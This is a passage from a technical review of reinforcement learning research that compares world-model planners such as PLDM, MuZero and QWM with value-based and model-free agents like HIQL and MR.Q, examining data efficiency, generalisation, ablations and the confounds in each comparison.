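With plentiful, good data, the planner did worst. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it benefits less from well-directed movement in the recordings because it uses the recordings only to learn the dynamics. When the data contained no episodes through the door, the planner did better than the four goal-conditioned methods but far worse than HILP. Its lead over HIQL is uncertain, because HIQL's success rate had a standard deviation of 13.8 points between runs.

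The planner worked best when data were scarce. It reached almost half of the goals with only a few thousand transitions. HILP needed more data than any other method.

PLDM and HILP also performed best on datasets with short episodes or random movement. Getting from one bottom corner to the other takes about 90 steps, but one dataset contained only 16-step episodes. In another, the agent moved at random and rarely went far from its starting point. The goal-conditioned methods did badly on both. Their training goals come from the same episode as the starting state, so distant goals never appear in training. Taking goals from other episodes didn't help. A dynamics model can be learned from single steps and used to make a long plan, but HILP's results show that an agent can also combine partial trajectories without one.

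### New layouts and new tasks

The second environment tested generalisation to new mazes. Each maze was a 4 by 4 grid of open cells and walls, which the agent saw from above. Sobal and colleagues trained the methods on 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts, with a million transitions in each case, then tested them on 40 new layouts. PLDM did best and could solve new mazes after training on only five layouts, while the other methods largely failed. The other methods also got worse as the test mazes became less similar to the training mazes. When trained and tested on one fixed maze, every method reached at least 97% of the goals, so the failures on new mazes were due to poor generalisation.

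This agrees with the results from the small mazes, but PLDM's architecture also favours models in which a move depends only on nearby walls. Its predictor has three convolutional layers, which compute each point of the predicted 26 by 26 map mainly from a 7 by 7 patch of the current map and apply the same rule everywhere. Some of PLDM's advantage may therefore come from this design, and the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary network would learn equally local dynamics.

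A dynamics model can also be reused when the task changes. In one test, the agent had to avoid a pursuer rather than reach a goal. PLDM could do this without further training by maximising the distance to the pursuer's position instead of minimising it. HILP could reverse its direction of movement, but it escaped less often.

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) analyses why a shared model can help with many tasks. In the simplest setting, the tasks have the same dynamics but different, known rewards. A recorded transition is informative about every task, while an expert's action shows only what to do in one. With a fixed number of episodes, the upper bound on the planner's error doesn't depend on the number of tasks, but an imitation learner's worst-case error grows with it.

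The theorem guarantees an advantage for planning only when the number of tasks exceeds roughly H⁴SA/ε, where H is the episode length, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the allowed error. For 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and an error of 0.1, that is 50 million tasks, ignoring constants. The theorem compares planning with imitation, not value learning. A value learner that knew the rewards could also reuse each transition for every task by replaying it with that task's reward.

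Planning doesn't always generalise better on larger benchmarks. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) tested a planner that has no value function on OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals from fixed data. The planner succeeded in 60% of trials on average, compared with 71.3% for HIQL. Another model-based method, ALPS, did best in four of the five environments. A graph search over groups of states helped it on long tasks. The outcome therefore depends on the planning method as well as the learned model.

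Planning is also slow. PLDM took 13.4 seconds per episode in the two-room environment, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, reduced the computation planning needs by training a network to improve plans. Their planner matched or outperformed existing planners on navigation and robot tasks, with a thousandth of the model rollouts that the strongest alternative needed. They trained the network by using TD learning to fit a value function to imagined outcomes, so the planner still depends on learned values.

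### Prediction as an extra training signal

Training a network to predict the future can improve an agent even if the agent never plans. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. They trained agents on 500 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. The baseline was a Q-learning agent with the same code base, network architecture and replay method as MuZero. Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest possible score in each game.

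| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning, also trained to predict like MuZero | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also trained to reconstruct images | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also trained to recognise the correct future observation | 0.63 |
| MuZero, also trained to predict its own future features | 0.64 |

MuZero scored 0.14 higher than Q-learning. Of that gain, 0.09 appeared when the Q-learning agent learned a model but didn't use it to plan. The remaining 0.05 came from using the model to choose actions and compute training targets.

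The last three agents in the table were trained to learn more about their observations than predicting rewards, values and actions requires. Anand and colleagues examined what the networks had learned in two of the games. In one, ordinary MuZero's predictions five steps ahead had lost the character's position, while those of the version trained to reconstruct images retained it. This suggests that value-equivalent training can leave out details that matter for generalisation.

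The extra prediction made little difference when there were only 10 training levels, but it helped substantially with 100 or more. It may therefore need varied experience, which is different from having many transitions. It did not help with new reward functions in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. After training on 45 tasks, Q-learning succeeded in 10.8% of trials on new tasks without further training, MuZero in 17.7%, and MuZero with image reconstruction in 18.5%. After training on 10 tasks, reconstruction lowered MuZero's success rate from 26.5% to 25.0%.

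*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) removes planning altogether. Its agent, MR.Q, has an encoder that turns a state and action into a feature vector. A linear layer uses this vector to predict the reward, the next state's features and whether the episode ends, and the encoder is trained through these predictions. A separate value network takes the vector as input and trains only on real transitions, so the model is never used to fill in a missing Bellman equation.

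Predictive features can still change how the network generalises. In the maze with a wall in the centre, for example, moving up into the wall and standing still give the same reward and next state. An encoder trained to predict these outcomes may give the two actions similar features, so updating the value of one will also change the value of the other. This can improve the value estimate for an action missing from the data if the encoder correctly predicts that the wall blocks it.

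MR.Q's design starts from the link Parr and colleagues found between linear values and linear models. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if values, rewards and next features are all linear in the current features, the value error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a combination of the reward and feature prediction errors, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 100. MR.Q uses a nonlinear value network and a different prediction target, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

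MR.Q used the same settings on 118 tasks. It had the highest average score on the DeepMind Control Suite, both from images and from numerical states. On OpenAI Gym's simulated robots, it scored slightly below TD7, a model-free agent that also learns features by predicting future states. On Atari, it scored below DreamerV3, which trains on imagined rollouts and has 40 times as many parameters.

The ablations, which each change one part of the agent, are more informative about the role of prediction. The table gives the average change in score over five runs. Gym scores are relative to TD3 (a standard model-free agent), control scores are fractions of the maximum, and Atari scores are relative to human performance.

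| Change to MR.Q | Gym | Control, states | Control, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the encoder on values, without prediction | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
| Use a linear value function | −1.17 | −0.58 | −0.41 | −1.35 |
| Bootstrap after one step instead of several | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.70 |
| Predict only one step ahead | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |

Removing prediction lowered the score on all four benchmarks even though the agent kept its encoder and value network, which is good evidence that the extra training signal itself was useful. Switching to one-step bootstrapping did almost as much harm on Atari, so prediction wasn't the only important part of the design. The poor results with a linear value function also show that the learned features didn't make values linear, which was the aim of the theory.

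Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later compared MR.Q with Newt, an agent that plans with one world model shared across many tasks. Fujimoto also co-authored the study. Both agents had the same number of interactions with the environments. On 200 tasks, MR.Q led 0.11 to 0.08 after two million steps, but the two finished with similar scores. The researchers then fine-tuned both agents separately on each of 28 new tasks. After 200,000 steps, MR.Q averaged 0.62 and Newt 0.55, and MR.Q was ahead on 17 of the tasks.

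These results show that an agent can do without planning on such tasks, but they don't show that predictive features explain MR.Q's lead over Newt. A version of TD3 with no encoder or predictive training matched or outperformed Newt in all four groups of tasks it was tested on. MR.Q outperformed this TD3 agent in three of the groups and roughly matched it in the fourth. Removing the encoder also changed the network's architecture, so this comparison is less controlled than the first row of the MR.Q ablations.

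Obando-Ceron and colleagues also added predictive features to PPO, a policy gradient method, in two simulated robot tasks. The features improved PPO at all four network sizes tested, while enlarging the network without them helped little or not at all. Extra parameters alone therefore can't explain the improvement in these tasks.

Prediction can also help robot policies that don't learn values. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports that, with matched training data, removing the world model lowered success from 97.4% to 96.1% on the LIBERO robot tasks and from 72.7% to 65.5% on the harder LIBERO-Plus tasks. Removing only the prediction loss produced most of this decline.

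### Searching with values learned from real data

An agent can also keep value learning and prediction separate until it has to act. In *Q-Learning with World Models*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a value network and a policy on real transitions and used a dynamics model only for search. Their method, QWM, takes several candidate actions from the policy, predicts the state that follows each one, and repeats this for a few steps. It scores each candidate by combining the value network's estimate for that action with the network's estimates for the predicted future.

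This can change which action the agent chooses. In a simplified example with one step of search, the network values two actions at 0.58 and 0.55, and the best actions in their predicted next states at 0.2 and 0.9. If future estimates have a weight of 0.1, as in the main experiments, the scores are 0.58 + 0.02 = 0.60 and 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64, so the agent switches to the second action.

The difference between 0.58 and 0.2 is a Bellman error. If the value network satisfied the best policy's Bellman equation everywhere and the model were exact, this search would not change which action looks best. Search thus applies the Bellman equation to actions that may be missing from the data, but it doesn't train the value network on the result.

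Dong and colleagues tested QWM on four simulated robot-arm tasks, including picking up an object and hanging a tool on a stand. They added search to two existing algorithms, EXPO and RLPD, while keeping the demonstrations, number of interactions and training settings the same. Both algorithms learned faster with search, and for EXPO the gains were largest on the harder tasks. Searching two steps ahead generally worked best. Dong and colleagues suggest that errors in the model and the value estimates can make longer searches less effective.

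They also compared agents that searched only while collecting data, only during evaluation, or during both. Searching during both gave the most consistent improvement. Search during evaluation improves the agent's choices without changing its values. Search during data collection can improve the values, but only by giving the agent different experience. Neither effect shows that a model leads to a better value function from the same data.

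On five further tasks with camera images, QWM also did better than EXPO overall, using search only to collect data. Its world model for these tasks was a fine-tuned video generator with five billion parameters. The generator's earlier training provided information about how objects move that the robot data alone might not have supplied.

### What else changes with the model

Each of these comparisons changes something other than the information that a model adds to the value function. The table lists the main differences in four of them.

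| Comparison | Held fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM and HIQL | Recorded transitions | Training objective, some of the network design, planning, computation per action |
| MuZero and Q-learning with a model | Code base, replay method, number of frames | Search, training targets, experience collected |
| MR.Q with and without prediction | Most of the agent's design | Encoder's training signal, experience collected |
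| QWM and EXPO | Demonstrations, number of interactions, training settings | Search, experience collected, computation per action |

The agents in the last three rows learn from different experience because they collect their own data. PLDM and HIQL learn from the same transitions, but PLDM has no value function, so its success can't show that a model improves a value function.

Compared agents can also differ in how much they are trained. QWM made 20 updates per environment step, while EfficientZero V2, a model-based agent in the same study, made 0.4, following its developers' recommendation. EfficientZero V2 and another model-based agent, TD-MPC2, succeeded only on the easiest of the four robot-arm tasks. Dong and colleagues attribute QWM's advantage partly to training its values on real transitions, but the difference in updates could also have contributed. The comparisons with EXPO and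 RLPD are stronger evidence because those agents made as many updates as QWM.

The amount of computation per action affects performance even without a dynamics model. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an ordinary feedforward network with one that had a similar number of parameters but could repeat its computation several times before choosing an action. Performance increased significantly with more repetitions, and the network with ten repetitions did better than the ordinary one on every task. A planner's advantage could therefore come partly from spending more computation on each decision.

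How researchers train a model can matter as much as whether the agent has one. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) trained a model to predict several steps ahead instead of one, which raised planning success on a navigation task from 52.8% to 69.6% with the same architecture, initial weights and amount of training. A planner may therefore lose to a value-based agent because its model was poorly trained. Similarly, Rainbow, a value-based agent, lost to SimPLe because it made too few updates.

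A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better decisions either. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) describes two models whose prediction errors fell by the same amount during further training. One got better at choosing between plans for pushing a block, but the other got no better at choosing between plans for moving a cube. If a model overestimates the outcome of every plan by the same amount, correcting the error doesn't change which plan looks best. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the improvement in plan selection correlated strongly (0.82) with the reduction in the part of the error that affects the planner's choice.
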